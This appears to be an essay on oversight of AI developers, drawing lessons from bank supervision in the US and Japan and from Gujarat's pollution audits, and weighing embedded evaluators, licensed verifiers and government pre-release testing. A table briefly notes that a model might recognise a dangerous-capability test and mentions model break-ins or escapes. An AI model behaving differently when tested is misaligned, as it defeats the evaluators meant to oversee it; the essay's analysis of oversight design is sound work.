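Giving every monitor the power to stop the developer would be a mistake. If three independent monitors each have a 5 per cent chance of raising a false alarm on a safe training run, and any one of them can halt it, they would wrongly halt about 14 per cent of safe runs. It would be better to let each monitor report separately and have one authority decide whether to halt the run.

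### Triggers fixed in advance

A monitor with discretion can keep delaying action. The US Congress tried to prevent this among bank supervisors in 1991, after a wave of failures among savings institutions, by introducing prompt corrective action. Under this system, a supervisor must impose stricter measures as a bank's capital falls through a series of fixed levels, and must normally close the bank within 90 days once it reaches the lowest level.

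The rule limits delay but does not make supervisors act early enough. More than 400 American banks failed between 2008 and 2011, many at considerable cost to the deposit insurance fund. Reported capital is a late signal, since it falls only when a bank recognises its losses.

Japan's experience is more discouraging. A version of prompt corrective action took effect there in April 1998, but it did not end the evergreening and may have given banks another reason to hide losses. Banks also found ways to report more capital, probably most importantly by counting deferred tax assets.

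A bank that sets aside ¥100 million for a bad loan may have to wait before deducting the loss from its taxable profit. If the tax rate is 40 per cent, it expects to save ¥40 million in tax later. Japanese banks could count that expected saving as an asset, so the bank's reported capital would fall by only ¥60 million. But the saving is worthless if the bank makes no profit within five years. Hoshi and Kashyap report that by March 2002 these tax assets made up ¥10.6 trillion of the banks' ¥30.2 trillion of core capital. A bank could increase them by making optimistic profit forecasts. Matsubayashi gives the example of UFJ, which lost more than ¥1 trillion in 2001 and then forecast profits of ¥120 billion and ¥330 billion for the next two years.

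The trigger eventually worked at Resona, but only after someone independent corrected the bank's capital ratio. The bank's outside auditor would accept only three years' worth of future tax savings, which cut the ratio to 2 per cent, below the 4 per cent minimum, and the government had to step in. In December 2002 the FSA also reduced the time banks had to restore their capital, from three years to one.

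An AI version would need a quantity that the developer cannot easily manage. None of the obvious candidates is ideal:

| Possible trigger | Link to danger | How a developer could manage it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used | Weak, since safe and dangerous models can use the same amount | Split the work between suppliers |
| Score on a test of dangerous abilities | Closer | Test half-heartedly, or use a model that recognises the test |
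| A known break-in or escape by a model | Direct, but only after the event | Avoid searching the logs |

The last trigger would be useful even though it comes late. A rule requiring disclosure within seven days of discovery would have brought OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach forward by at least three weeks. But it might also have given OpenAI a reason to search the logs less, so the rule would have to include a duty to search them on a fixed schedule.

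### Current proposals for AI developers

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants evaluators to work inside AI developers. He committed Anthropic to this in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he then proposed a law that would require it, along with risk assessments, testing and auditing, and limits on how fast AI advances.

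By mid-October, six staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, had started work at Anthropic with access much like an employee's. This does much to solve the information problem. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that embedded evaluators can observe a model during training, follow decisions about it and talk directly to staff. No ordinary investor or compute provider has a right to all of that. METR will publish its results, and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can still require METR to remove certain sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Some redaction is reasonable, but outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic uses it only for real secrets.

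The arrangement is weaker on independence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess, which rules out the investors considered earlier. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture, a consulting firm, to provide a second team. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this preference is right.

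SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is understaffed, has close social ties to people at AI companies, and has only authority that Anthropic can take back. METR has acknowledged the social ties. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks, but a bank cannot remove its supervisor. The objection about authority is correct for Anthropic's voluntary scheme, but it would not apply under a law that guaranteed evaluators access, which Amodei now supports.

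The government could also license private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, to check developers against official goals. Licensing would set a minimum standard of competence, and competition between the bodies might produce better tests. But if developers chose and paid their verifiers, the system would resemble Gujarat's before the reform, when auditors were also licensed and could lose their licences. The licensing agency would need to repeat some of the tests itself, and either assign verifiers to developers or at least control the verifiers' fees.

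OpenAI has proposed a compulsory test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, before a developer releases a model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that CAISI could not block the release, and that the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. The deadline would therefore favour the developer whenever the government was short of staff. Requiring the developer to wait until CAISI had finished would make the test much stronger, but would also let a slow agency hold up safe products.

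Existing law requires less. In June, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* described mandatory independent evaluation as going beyond what California and New York required. Signatories to the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI commit to using outside evaluators in some circumstances, but signing is voluntary. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* notes that the European Commission plans to focus on whether signatories follow the code, and has promised them "increased trust". The underlying AI Act is binding and allows the Commission to restrict a model or have it withdrawn.

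| Arrangement | Who pays the assessor | Who sees inside | Who can stop the developer | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside Anthropic | Anthropic, in Accenture's case | METR and Accenture | Anthropic alone | Nobody formally, as no standards exist |
| Licensed verification bodies | Probably the developer | The licensed body | The government, if the law allows it | The licensing agency |
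| OpenAI's proposed CAISI test | Taxpayers | CAISI | Not CAISI | The rest of government |
| EU code of practice | Usually the developer | Outside evaluators, in some cases | The European Commission, under the AI Act | The European Commission |
| California and New York laws | No assessor required | Mainly the developer | No assessor | No assessor |
| Gujarat's reformed audits, for comparison | A central pool | The assigned auditor | The state regulator | A second team that repeats readings |

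None of the AI arrangements combines outside payment, inside access, power to stop the developer and a regular check on the assessor. The evaluators inside Anthropic would come closest if they had legal protection and were paid from a common fund, and if a public authority could act on what they found. Amodei already supports part of this. In June he called for compulsory testing and said the government should be able to block dangerous AI, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

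### The case against public examiners

Most of these remedies end with a government body that inspects, pays or decides, and governments have often done this badly. Japan's Ministry of Finance delayed action for most of the 1990s. Its successor was hardly better at first. The minister in charge saw no need for public money about a year before the government had to rescue Resona.

Even the successful clean-up had conflicting aims. The programme made banks admit their bad loans, but it also threatened them with official orders if they fell far short of their plans for lending to small firms, and set up a hotline for firms that felt they had been unfairly refused loans. Protecting sound small firms was sensible, but it also gave banks a reason to keep lending to weak ones. An AI regulator that also had to promote investment would face a similar conflict.

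Expertise may be the harder problem. An official who can judge a frontier model could earn far more at a developer, and AI methods change faster than those of bank lending. Still, a small team may be enough. The FSA's special team for examining reconstruction plans had 11 members, including a restructuring expert from the private sector and a law professor, and reviewed the plans of 127 large borrowers within about five months. Because the United States has only about five frontier developers, the Institute for Security and Technology thinks government assessors could be faster than a private industry built from nothing.

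Private assessors would not remove the need for a capable government. Before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it barely read them. Better reports led to less pollution because the regulator could punish the plants they exposed.

Japan's supervisors improved after the prime minister replaced the minister and backed a numerical target with a deadline. That was partly luck, since another prime minister might have kept the old policy. But outsiders could also see whether the FSA was making progress, because the target and the gap between the banks' own grades and the inspectors' were published. An AI examiner could publish how long developers took to disclose each incident and how often its inspectors overruled a monitor's judgement. Both figures could be manipulated, but less easily than a general assurance that the developers are safe.
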